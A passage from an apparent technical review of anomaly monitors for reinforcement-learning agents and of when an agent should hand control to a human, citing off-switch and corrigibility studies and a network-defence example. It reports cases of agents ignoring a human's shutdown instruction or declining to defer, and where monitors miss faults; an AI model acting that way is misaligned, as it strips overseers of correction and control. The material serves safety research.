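| Readings shuffled over time | Recording | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Recording | 0.997 | 1% |
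| Readings arrive late | Recording | 0.697 | 85% |
| Jammed control | Live | 0.919 | 51% |
| All movements scaled up | Live | 0.927 | 17% |
| Movements scaled up gradually | Live | 0.869 | 49% |
| Movements scaled up only for one action | Live | 0.636 | 88% |

Faults that produce odd readings are easy to detect. Late readings are much harder to detect, because each one is a normal state that was correct a few steps earlier.

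The hardest fault to detect was the one that changes the dynamics only when the spacecraft fires its main engine. The best AUROC was 0.636, from PEDM. Some of this poor result may come from the labels, because the test counts every step after the fault starts as faulty, whether or not the engine fires. If the engine fired on 27% of those steps and the others looked normal, a monitor that detected every altered step would still score only 0.5 + 0.27/2, or about 0.64. Mittag and colleagues later left this fault out of their LunarLander tests because the condition that triggers it was too rare or too common in normal flight for at least one policy.

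The main results also come from strong faults. The score of 0.927 for scaled movements matches PEDM's result at severity 0.8, where every movement is 2.2 times its normal size. At severity 0.1, where movements are 15% larger, PEDM scored 0.608 and had to flag 70% of the clean steps to catch 95% of the faulty ones.

### Results from the ACTI study

In the much larger ACTI study, Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten policies in each. Besides LunarLander, they used Acrobot (a jointed pendulum that the agent swings upwards), three simulated legged robots, and a small version of the game Breakout. ACTI had the highest average AUROC, at 0.958, and PEDM scored 0.917.

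| Environment | Actions | ACTI | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Discrete | 0.934 | 0.885 |
| Acrobot | Discrete | 0.951 | 0.904 |
| HalfCheetah | Continuous | 0.986 | 0.969 |
| Ant | Continuous | 0.982 | 0.961 |
| Humanoid | Continuous | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| Breakout | Discrete | 0.909 | 0.805 |

ACTI's lead was largest for weak faults. At the lowest of the five fault strengths, it scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827. However, ACTI still raised false alarms on 12.8% of clean steps when its threshold was low enough to catch 95% of faulty ones.

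These averages cover only four faults: noise, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings, and a jammed control. Mittag and colleagues included only faults whose effect they could control in all six environments, and only these four qualified. They had planned to require at least six faults but lowered the minimum after the screening, before running any detector. The rule was fair to the detectors, but it kept mostly easy faults. In OOD-RL-Bench, the best detectors averaged 0.978 on these four and 0.826 on the other five.

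The detectors scored lower on the remaining faults, in the environments where those faults qualified. On Acrobot, no detector scored above 0.65 for the fault tied to one action. On LunarLander, PEDM's AUROC for scaled movements averaged 0.790 over ten policies and five strengths, well below the 0.927 from the earlier test of one policy and one strength.

The study's most informative result is that the reverse model made no detectable contribution to ACTI's good performance. Mittag and colleagues had decided in advance to compare ACTI with ACTI-Forward, the version without the reverse model. ACTI's AUROC was 0.002 lower, with a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.001, so the largest average gain within the interval is about 0.001. ACTI-Forward also raised its first alarm about two steps sooner, which supports their recommendation to use it. Besides the overlap with the time-step correction, they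 suggest that the reverse model may add little because it learns from the same transitions as the forward model and so makes similar errors.

Most of ACTI's advantage over PEDM probably came from averaging. At the middle fault strength, averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC by 0.040, and the time-step correction added 0.009. ACTI's lead over PEDM, which scores each step separately, was 0.041. A plain forward model with neither addition scored 0.911, about 0.05 below ACTI-Forward, which roughly matches the two gains combined. Giving PEDM the same averaging would test this explanation.

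Including the action in the model's inputs raised the score by only 0.010 on average. In an earlier pilot, which used a single policy and compared late steps with early ones, the gain was 0.09. But the action matters much more for some faults. When LunarLander's readings arrived late, ACTI scored about 0.68 with actions and 0.517, close to chance, without them. Late readings follow one another normally, so the main sign of trouble is that they don't match the actions. A delayed feed would be a plausible fault in network defence, and a designer who relied on the average might leave out the actions, which are the input that reveals it.

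Mittag and colleagues also checked that clean twins don't hide real detections. They divided each pair of runs into blocks of 25 steps, randomly swapped the "faulty" and "clean" labels within blocks, and recalculated the AUROC 1,000 times. All fifteen detectors did significantly better with the true labels.

### Earlier benchmarks

The first benchmarks of this kind date from 2021. Danesh and Fern used seven control tasks and eight faults, with 10,000 clean runs per task and 1,000 faulty runs for each fault. They avoided faults that made the agent crash almost at once, because a crash is easy to detect and a monitor should give a warning before one. By contrast, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept only altered environments in which the trained agent failed, and reported each method's best results. The best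 of many results can look good even if a typical one doesn't, and their grid of settings had 90 altered versions of Cartpole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart.

Haider and colleagues added further scenarios in 2023, including altered body masses and mild and severe disturbances to actions. In 2024, Nasvytis and colleagues tested noise that became correlated over time. PEDM averaged 0.59 when the noise affected observations and 0.57 when it affected the state itself, barely better than chance. Their own detector, DEXTER, did better in almost every case. In the ACTI study, which had no such noise, PEDM scored slightly higher than DEXTER (0.917 against 0.905), so which detector does best depends on the faults the tester chooses.

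Danesh and Fern labelled the steps before a fault as normal and the later steps as abnormal. Nasvytis and colleagues did the same, as did Aljaafari and colleagues when they tested DEEDEE in 2025. Drift could therefore have affected these results, although PEDM's scores near 0.5 suggest that it did not raise every detector's score in every task.

### How much carries over to discrete states

Almost none of this evidence comes from agents with discrete states. LunarLander, Acrobot and Breakout have discrete actions, but the detectors received real numbers as states. LunarLander's state has six continuous quantities and two on/off signals for the landing legs. Breakout comes closest, but its binary pixels were projected into real numbers before the detectors received them. ACTI and PEDM both had their lowest scores on Breakout. The detectors may work less well on binary data, or the low scores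 may only reflect this game and this projection.

An older test by Sedlmeier and colleagues, the two-room grid, used discrete states, but it covered unfamiliar states and not changed dynamics. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro note that it used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of faulty cases caught.

Samaddar and colleagues tested their count-based monitor on the example network by counting the episodes and transitions it flagged, including after the attacker switched strategy. They did not report AUROC or compare the monitor with another detector. They explain that existing detectors for reinforcement learning assume continuous states, so they could not apply them directly. That is true of PEDM as published, but a model that predicts one of five patterns for each machine would have been a reasonable comparison. Without one, we cannot tell whether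 the count table is better than a simpler check, such as flagging any observation that never appeared in training.

The procedure transfers well to discrete states because frozen policies, separate data, live faults and clean twins don't require continuous ones. The published scores and some of the faults don't transfer.

Replacing missing readings with zero is easy to detect in LunarLander because many of its readings are almost never exactly zero. In the example network, four zeros mean that no activity was detected on a machine, which is probably the most common pattern. A fault that detectors caught almost perfectly in the robot tests could therefore be one of the hardest to notice here. Adding noise by flipping bits at random, by contrast, would make the test far too easy, because many machines would have patterns that the simulator never produces, and a count table would flag every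 one of them.

AUROC also works differently for a count table. With a threshold of zero, each step is either flagged or not, so most comparisons between steps are ties, which count as half. The formula becomes

AUROC = (1 + detection rate − false-alarm rate) / 2.

A monitor that flags 30% of faulty steps and almost no clean ones scores only about 0.65, even though it would probably raise an alarm within a few steps of the change and almost never before it. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is even less helpful, because this monitor can flag 95% of faulty steps only by flagging everything, which makes the rate 100%.

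### A fair test for the example network

A fair test would give every detector the same clean logs and the same faults. Most of the faults from the robot tests have a reasonable counterpart on the network:

| Fault | Version for the example network | What sets its strength |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Replace a machine's pattern with another valid one | Chance per machine and step |
| Missing readings | Report no activity on a machine | Number of machines affected |
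| Late readings | Deliver observations several steps late | Number of steps |
| Jammed control | Ignore the defender's command | Chance per step |
| Changed dynamics | Make exploits harder to detect | Detection rate, from 95% down to 10% |
| Change tied to one action | Make Restore fail on one server | Chance of failure |
| New attacker | Replace Meander's moves with B_line's | Share of moves replaced |

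The tester should apply all of these live, because even the sensor faults change what the defender does. An easy first check is to run the fault code at zero strength. The result should match the clean run exactly, as it did for Mittag and colleagues.

The table covers changed environments and corrupted observations but not unfamiliar states in an unchanged environment. Prashant and colleagues note that detectors of changed transitions can't identify such states. To include them, the tester could start some episodes with the attacker already on one of the operational hosts that B_line never touches. The results for these episodes should be reported separately, because an overall average could hide a monitor's complete failure to detect one type of unfamiliar situation.

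The test should include at least the count table, the per-machine surprise score with and without a running total, and ensemble disagreement. Two trivial baselines would also be useful, namely the clock and a check for observations missing from the log, which ignores the action and the previous state. If the clock scores anything other than 0.5, the comparison is flawed.

Many steps after a change are ordinary, so the tester should score whole stretches of an episode as well as single steps. For example, the tester could compare the highest score in the 20 steps after a fault begins with the highest score in the same 20 steps of the clean twin. The tester should set the detectors' thresholds so that each detector raises a false alarm in the same share of clean episodes, and can then report the share of faults each one detects within 5, 20 and 50 steps.

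The twin runs stay as similar as possible when the attacker, the defender and the sensors each draw from their own stream of random numbers. If they share one stream, a single extra draw after the fault will change every later event, even those unrelated to the fault. The comparison is then still valid on average, but noisier.

The test needs 8,000 faulty episodes, with 20 for each combination of ten defender policies, five strengths and eight faults (the seven in the table plus the unfamiliar starting states). At the speed that Samaddar and colleagues reported, these would take about 22 hours, which is manageable. Collecting training data would take much longer, because each policy needs its own log. Ten logs of 10,000 episodes would take about 270 hours per attacker, so a faster simulator or shorter logs would help.

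The tester should keep some faults hidden until the design is finished. Mittag and colleagues warn that future detectors may overfit to their public set of faults, and recommend testing on kinds of fault that the developers haven't used. This matters more in network defence, where attackers can also study published tests.

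## Deciding when to hand control to a human

Whether a false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If each alarm hands control to a human, it takes the human's time and helps only if the human avoids a failure that the agent would have caused.

### The cost rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should withhold its answer, an option now called the reject option. It should do so when its chance of being wrong is greater than the cost of withholding the answer divided by the cost of a mistake. For example, if sending a scanned letter to a clerk costs a tenth as much as misreading it, the machine should send every letter for which its best guess has less than a 90% chance of being right.

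Chow's rule gives the refusal a fixed price, as if the clerk were always right. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, use a version that allows for an expert who also makes mistakes. Asking is worthwhile if the expected reduction in loss exceeds the expert's fee. Applied to a hand-over, this becomes

E[loss if the agent continues] − E[loss if the human takes over] > c,

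where c is the cost of the human's time and both expectations use everything known at the moment of the alarm.

Suppose one step in 1,000 is out-of-distribution and the monitor detects 95% of these steps. Suppose also that on these steps the agent fails 50% of the time and the human 10%, so handing over control after a real alarm prevents 0.4 failures on average. If p is the share of alarms that are real, F is the loss from a failure and c is the loss from a hand-over, then handing over is worthwhile when 0.4 × p × F > c. The table shows the results over 100,000 steps at two false-alarm rates.

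| | 5% false alarms | 0.015% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar steps detected | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 15 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.9% | 86% |
| Hand-over pays if a failure costs more than | 134 times the human's time | about 3 times the human's time |

Both false-alarm rates are realistic. PEDM's rate was close to 5% with its threshold at the 95th percentile, and the rough estimate for the count table against Meander is 0.015%. The 95% detection rate is an assumption, and the count table may well detect less.

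A lower detection rate hardly affects the decision about a single alarm. If the quieter monitor detected only 30% of unfamiliar steps, 67% of its alarms would still be real, and handing over control would be worthwhile if a failure were at least 3.75 times as bad as the loss of the human's time. But the monitor would miss 70 of the 100 unfamiliar steps. When both the failures prevented and the human's time are counted, the noisier monitor is better if a failure is more than about 194 times as bad as the loss of that time. This comparison treats every step as a separate event, although a real change usually lasts for several steps and gives the monitor several chances to detect it.

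The calculation also assumes that the human does as well as the agent after a false alarm. This is doubtful, because false alarms occur in familiar situations, which the agent trained for. If only 1.9% of alarms are real and the human fails just 0.8 percentage points more often than the agent in familiar situations, hand-overs cause more failures than they prevent, so they are not worthwhile however serious a failure is. If 86% of alarms are real, hand-overs prevent more failures than they cause even if the human fails after every false alarm.

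### The off-switch game

So far the designer has decided in advance when the agent hands over control. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied whether an agent would choose to defer on its own. In their game, a robot is considering an action but does not know the action's value to a human, U. The robot wants whatever is best for the human. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and wait for the human to either approve it or switch the robot off.

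The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the human approves an action of value U. The first term is the expected value of waiting, and the second is the value of the robot's best choice without the human.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once yields 7 − 6 = 1 on average. A human who knows the value approves the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting yields 7 on average, and Δ is 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad. This is because the human's decision gives the robot information about U, and free information can't make the best decision worse.

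The robot gains from waiting only if the human's decision depends on U. If lightning operated the switch instead, the robot would get some fraction of E[U] by waiting, which is never more than it could get by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

A human who makes the wrong decision at rate e approves the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. Waiting then yields

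7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e,

which is more than 1 as long as e is below 0.46. A human who tosses a coin yields 0.5, so the robot should act at once. If asking also costs 2 points of the human's time, the limit on e falls to 0.31.

The two kinds of mistake need not be equally common. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula with a separate error rate for each. (The theorem has a misprint in its last term, but the proof has the correct version.) In the example, a human who blocks good actions at rate b and approves bad ones at rate g yields 7(1 − b) − 6g. Approving everything yields 1, the same as having no human, and blocking everything yields 0, which is worse than letting the robot act.

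Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a human who is less likely to choose wrongly when more is at stake. This seems optimistic for unfamiliar situations, because a new kind of attack can be both very damaging and very hard to recognise. They give a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car as an example of a human who shouldn't have an off switch.

### Why the agent's confidence matters

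The robot compares the options using its own probability estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose it estimates a 0.99 probability that the action is good, when the true probability is still 0.7. It calculates that acting yields 9.7 and waiting yields 9.9 − 10.1e, so it waits only if the human's error rate e is below 2%. If the human errs 10% of the time, the robot acts and gets 1 on average, although waiting would have yielded 5.7.

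A trained policy can be overconfident in an unfamiliar situation, and then it has little reason to defer to a human when it most needs to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers about such overconfidence, but they also warn that a robot that is less certain than its evidence justifies will defer more and be less useful. In their simulations, this loss of usefulness grew when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is a concern for a defender with 145 actions.

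*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons an agent might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain that it would learn what people actually prefer.

Ryan Carey's reply to the game, summarized in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper*, raises the more practical objection that the robot's willingness to defer depends on the designer having specified its beliefs and possible goals correctly. Carey argues for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, verified module works. A separate monitor with a fixed hand-over rule could be such a module. Its rule applies whatever the agent's policy recommends, so an overconfident policy cannot prevent the hand-over. But the monitor's designer has to make the comparison that the robot would have made, including an estimate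 of how reliable the human is.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes changing the agent's goals instead. The agent ranks its goals in strict order and puts safety goals, such as keeping the off switch available, ahead of task reward. It waits for the human even when an agent that maximised expected reward would not. The paper distinguishes being responsive to a human from being beneficial, because a responsive agent can still produce poor results.

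### Humans who err or know less

If a human gives many orders, an agent can learn from them and eventually recognise the bad ones. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that always follows orders with one that infers what the human wants from past orders. They prove that the best robot of the second kind does at least as well as the obedient one in every round, and that it obeys every order only if the human never errs. Its advantage eventually grows larger for less reliable humans, but takes longer to appear because their orders contain less information.

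That result requires a correct model of what the human might want. When Milli and colleagues left out some things the human cared about, the robot became less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that followed every order. A network-defense agent might have no concept of a payroll run, so it would treat an operator's order not to restore the payroll server as a mistake. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model made the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues conclude that, for now, robots should err on the side of obedience. Their argument seems particularly strong for unfamiliar situations, where the agent's model is most likely to lack something important.

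The human may also have less information than the agent. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and switching the assistant off is worth zero.

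| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should approve on version 2.0, where the average value is +2, and refuse on version 1.0, where it is −1. The average over all four cases is then 1. The assistant does better if it asks only about modern code and runs legacy code immediately, since running legacy code can lose only 1 point but may gain 3. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Under the best strategy, the assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational.

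If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, the human would run exactly the two good combinations, and waiting would yield (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one party can pass on everything it knows, the other can make the decision alone. But giving the human only some more information, or allowing only limited communication, can mean that the assistant defers less often under the best strategy. So a monitor's alarm may be much less valuable with no explanation than if it includes what the agent has observed.

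*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines games that have many rounds and in which using the human's attention carries a penalty. One example has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The robot proposes the bad action first, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot's best strategy is to ignore the instruction and propose the other action, because 99 rounds remain. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", fixes this, since the human can then reject one action without ending the game. Similarly, an operator's controls could have separate buttons for blocking one command and for taking over.

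When each question carries a penalty, the best robot asks only when it is uncertain enough to justify the penalty. Freedman and Gleave think this may be better than having a household robot ask permission before picking up each mug. They also note that people find long plans harder to judge than single actions, so a robot that asks less often by proposing longer plans will get less reliable answers.

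### Asking a mentor to avoid catastrophe

The examples so far add up gains and losses, so they don't cover failures that no good result can make up for. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models these failures by multiplying payoffs instead. At each step, the agent receives an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of completing the whole run without a catastrophe.

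The agent never learns these probabilities, only the mentor's answers. Its regret after T steps is

R_T = Π μ_t(x_t, mentor's action) − Π μ_t(x_t, agent's action),

where μ_t is the payoff function at step t and x_t is the input. In words, regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's, on the same inputs.

An agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, so rare mistakes matter much more than they do in an average. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step go to zero. Avoiding catastrophe requires the total risk over all steps to go to zero, which is much stricter. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, and each mistake carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. Its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but its chance of survival falls from 37% to about 0.004%.

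The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization, and define it as

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖,

where π is the mentor's policy and L is a constant. If the mentor demonstrated an action for a similar input x′, taking that action for x can add only a little risk, and the limit is proportional to the distance between the inputs.

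Plaut and colleagues prove that, even under this assumption, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps has worst-case regret that approaches 1 as T grows. This means that in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help in the others, so the agent has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked.

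For example, with a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, at least 90% of the sections never get a question, so the agent guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of getting through all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited flexibility. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, which, with two actions, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. The class of rules "restore if more than k machines show activity" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule restores for an input with fewer active machines but not for one with more. Plaut and colleagues prove their main result for finite VC dimension, provided the inputs don't concentrate too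 heavily in small regions. They also prove it for inputs an adversary chooses, using a stricter measure called the Littlestone dimension.

Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It sometimes asks the mentor what to do, at random times, and reduces the weight of policies that would have answered differently. At each step it picks a policy according to the weights. Before taking the proposed action, it finds the nearest earlier input for which the mentor gave that same action. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent asks for help. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be.

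As T grows, both the regret and the share of steps with a question go to zero. For inputs with n dimensions, the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and constants. The guarantee becomes very weak as n grows:

| Dimensions | Share of a million steps with a question | Increase in T needed to halve the regret |
|---|---|---|
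| 1 | 10% | 8 times |
| 13 | 77% | 134 million times |
| 52 | 94% | 4 × 10^31 times |

The last two rows correspond to one number per machine and one number per bit in the example network. These figures describe what the theorem guarantees. The algorithm could do better in practice, but the theorem gives no useful assurance for a system of this size.

Discrete states can also make the local generalization assumption uninformative. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the assumption doesn't constrain inputs that are 1/L or more apart. If distance is the number of differing bits, and changing one bit can make a safe action disastrous, then L must be at least 1 and the assumption gives no information about any two different states. Without a distance, the agent can still ask for help the first time it encounters each state. Earlier theoretical work used a similar approach for finite sets of states,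 but its regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of states.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to Markov decision processes in which some steps can't be undone. The agent's actions now affect which states it reaches, so regret is the gap between its total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided, its regret grows on every later step. The average regret per step still goes to zero, as does the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

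The paper acknowledges that its bounds barely improve with time when n is large, though starting from existing data could help considerably. The proof needs exact distances between states, which the paper compares to having a perfect OOD detector. A real monitor misses some unfamiliar situations, and the proof puts no useful limit on the damage from a mistake in one of those. The proof also assumes that the agent can observe the full state, but the defender in the example network receives only 52 bits about a much larger hidden state.

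Both papers define regret relative to the mentor, so an agent that matches a poor mentor has no regret but may still cause a catastrophe. The 2024 paper suggests that if nobody can find a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

When no mentor is available, the agent may have to abstain from acting. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can follow its existing policy or abstain and receive a reward of zero. The policy's reward has an upper limit but no lower one. They prove that an agent that always acts on its first input can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough.

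Caution fails too if every input is far from familiar. The policy might earn 1 point on every step, all of which an agent that always abstains would miss, or it might be so bad that trying it once would lose more points than the agent could ever regain. No algorithm does well in both cases. Network defence is harder still, because abstaining does not score zero there: an attacker who already has a foothold can keep going while the defender does nothing.

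### Learning to defer

The cost rule needs estimates of how the agent and the human would each perform. Learning to defer gets these estimates from data and trains a router, a model that assigns each input to whichever decision-maker has the lower expected cost. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes learning to defer as an extension of the work on abstention that goes back to Chow.

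Each decision-maker j has a cost c_j, which is the loss from its decision plus a fee. The best router chooses the decision-maker with the smallest average cost for the input. In this invented example, a failure has a loss of 1, the human's fee is 0.1 and the agent has no fee.

| Situation | Agent fails | Human fails | Agent's cost | Human's cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of a user host | 4% | 3% | 0.04 | 0.13 | Agent |
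| Exploit on an enterprise server | 30% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.20 | Human |
| Activity on many machines at once | 60% | 55% | 0.60 | 0.65 | Agent |

Chow's rule, which considers only the agent's chance of error, would also hand control to the human in the third situation. That would waste the human's time, because the human does hardly any better than the agent there. Training on the human's record as well as the agent's has the main advantage of avoiding such hand-overs.

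The choice itself is either one decision-maker or the other, which is difficult to optimise directly. The usual solution is a smoother training loss,

Σ (C − c_j) × (−log p_j(x)),

where p_j(x) is the probability that the router gives to decision-maker j, and C is an upper limit on the costs. A cheaper decision-maker has a larger weight, so training raises its probability. With C = 1.1, the best probabilities for the exploit are proportional to 0.8 for the agent and 0.9 for the human, or 47% and 53%. The router picks the larger. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues prove that a router's decisions approach the best possible ones as its training loss approaches the minimum.

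In their setting, every training record includes the correct answer and what each expert would have predicted without further help. The agent's predictions are easy to obtain, but the human's take a lot of time. If an analyst needed 30 seconds per decision, labelling the million transitions in one of Samaddar and colleagues' logs would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four working years. A 1% sample would take about 83 hours but would include very few rare situations.

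The effect of a decision on a network is also harder to record than a forecast. If a human restores a server, every later observation may change, so a log of the agent's run doesn't include what would have happened under the human's control. The designer would have to restart the simulator from the same point and let the human take over to find out.

A router can also learn while in use. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues study this for predictions such as tomorrow's temperature, where consulting an expert doesn't affect the outcome. The router sees an expert's answer only when it consults that expert, so if it stops, it can't learn whether the expert has become more useful. Their method therefore favours experts whose value is still uncertain. It also learns to correct experts' answers. For example, a forecaster who is always a few degrees too high becomes useful once the router subtracts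 the error.

Favouring an expert of uncertain skill is reasonable when the only losses from a poor answer are a fee and a somewhat worse forecast. Handing over control during an attack is riskier, because an unsuitable human can make matters worse. But leaving the agent in charge until the human has a proven record is no safer if the agent may cause irreversible damage.

Learning to defer is hardest in novel situations, because the router is trained on records of how the agent and the human performed, and there are no records of similar cases. Like a policy, the router still returns an answer for every input. If a new attack resembles something the agent used to handle well, the router will probably leave the agent in control. Collecting more data helps only with situations that someone has already encountered or thought to simulate.

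A learned router can therefore decide whether to hand control to a human in familiar situations, including those where the agent is known to be weak. An OOD monitor can detect when the router's estimates no longer apply. In those cases, the designer has to rely on rougher estimates, such as the agent's average failure rate across many simulated changes.

### From "unfamiliar" to "the human would do better"

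An unfamiliar transition justifies a hand-over only if it is likely enough that the agent will fail where the human would not. The earlier calculation assumed that their failure rates differ by 0.4, and its result depends heavily on that assumption.

| Agent's failure rate minus the human's | Break-even cost of a failure, 1.9% of alarms real | Break-even cost of a failure, 86% of alarms real |
|---|---|---|
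| 0.4 | 134 times the human's time | 3 times |
| 0.1 | 536 times | 12 times |
| 0.01 | About 5,400 times | 116 times |
| 0 or less | Never pays | Never pays |

An agent can cope with unfamiliar conditions, as it did in Haider and colleagues' pole-balancing task, where handing control to a human would have gained almost nothing. Agents also fail in familiar situations that they never learned to handle, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor would not be expected to raise an alarm in those situations.

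It is just as uncertain whether a human would do better than the agent. The defender's sensors miss most of the evidence of the stealthy exploit, so an analyst who sees only the same 52 bits as the agent might do no better. An analyst who can also read the server's logs, or ask a colleague whether the factory is running maintenance, has an advantage. Garber and colleagues prove that a fully rational agent never needs to defer to someone whose observations add nothing to its own. Real agents are not fully rational, so a human may still help by reasoning better about the same evidence, but that needs to be tested.

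The monitor would be more useful if it estimated the consequences of a change as well as its unfamiliarity. In the example network, an unseen transition on a user host might reduce the agent's score by 0.1 points per step, while one that leads to the operational server could reduce it by 10. If failure is equally likely in both cases, the second alarm justifies a hundred times as much of the human's time. A monitor that uses one threshold for both will call the human either too often about user hosts or too rarely about the operational server.

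A designer can measure the agent's side of the cost rule in a simulator by introducing each type of change, leaving the agent in control after the alarm and recording its losses. Measuring the human's side requires people to take over in the same episodes, with the information and time they would have on a live network. People's failure rate may also change over months of answering alarms, so one measurement may not be enough.

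## Carrying out the hand-over

After an alarm, a human needs time to notice it, understand the situation and choose an action. Something else has to control the system until then, so the designer must pair the call for help with one of four other choices.

| Choice | Reasonable when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent continue | Its mistakes would be cheap or reversible | Damage builds up before the human acts |
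| Stop | Nothing gets worse while the system waits | The stop itself does harm |
| Take a fallback action | Tests show that the action is better than the agent's own choice | Every false alarm causes an interruption |
| Switch to another policy | A trained policy exists for the new conditions | The new policy may not suit the situation |

Stopping is cautious for the robot on the tiled floor, but in the example network it means choosing Sleep while the attacker carries on and the defender keeps losing points.

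Waymo's driverless taxis did harm by stopping in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city. The taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation before crossing. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 of the taxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

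A car can usually stop more safely at the side of the road. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, several companies described pulling over as their fallback for a lost connection. The report points out that this assumes the car can pull over without human guidance.

### Testing the fallback against the agent

A fallback action is useful only if it is better than what the agent would have done. In *DR-MPC*, Han, Thomas and colleagues (2024) tested one on a robot that learns to move through crowds. Their monitor treats a state as unfamiliar if its hundredth-nearest neighbour among the stored states is too far away. A second check simulates the robot's proposed action for two seconds, assuming that people keep walking at their current speed. The robot takes a substitute action only if the state is unfamiliar and the simulation predicts trouble,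 so after a false alarm it still takes its proposed action if that action passes the second check.

In simulation, the second check was too cautious. Early in training, 21% of the actions it rejected would have caused a collision on the next step, but by the end only 5% would have. The fallback also caused some collisions. In those cases, the learned policy would have collided too 90% of the time early in training, but only 3% of the time by the end.

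A fallback that protects an agent early in training can hinder a well-trained one, so the designer should test it again whenever the policy improves. Han and colleagues still consider the check useful around inattentive people, who are more likely than the simulated pedestrians to keep walking straight ahead.

### Restoring a machine and switching policy

Samaddar and colleagues combined a fallback action with a change of policy. They added their monitor to the defender's behaviour tree, where it checks every step. The tree runs as usual unless the monitor finds an unfamiliar transition, in which case the tree restores the affected machine to a known clean state and then runs its existing branch for choosing a policy.

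They tested this in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps against RedSwitch, the attacker that starts as Meander and changes to B_line. The defender had a policy and a PNN for each strategy. They report that the monitor raised an alarm one step after the switch. The defender restored the machine in that same step and changed to its B_line policy in the next. The network then returned to familiar behaviour, with 0 to 2 out-of-distribution transitions per episode.

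They ran another 1,000 episodes without the Restore action. The alarm came just as quickly and the defender still changed policy, but the network moved into more unseen states and the alarms continued. This is probably because the B_line log covers only attacks that B_line carried out from the start. An attacker that has spent thirty steps as Meander may have left the network in a state that B_line never produces.

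The range of 0 to 2 out-of-distribution transitions includes episodes in which the monitor never raised an alarm, although the attacker was supposed to switch. Some switches may have come too late to have any effect, but others could be missed detections. The comparison over 1,000 episodes counts unfamiliar transitions rather than damage. Restoring a machine makes the network look more like the training data, so it tends to reduce the number of alarms whether or not it reduces the defender's losses.

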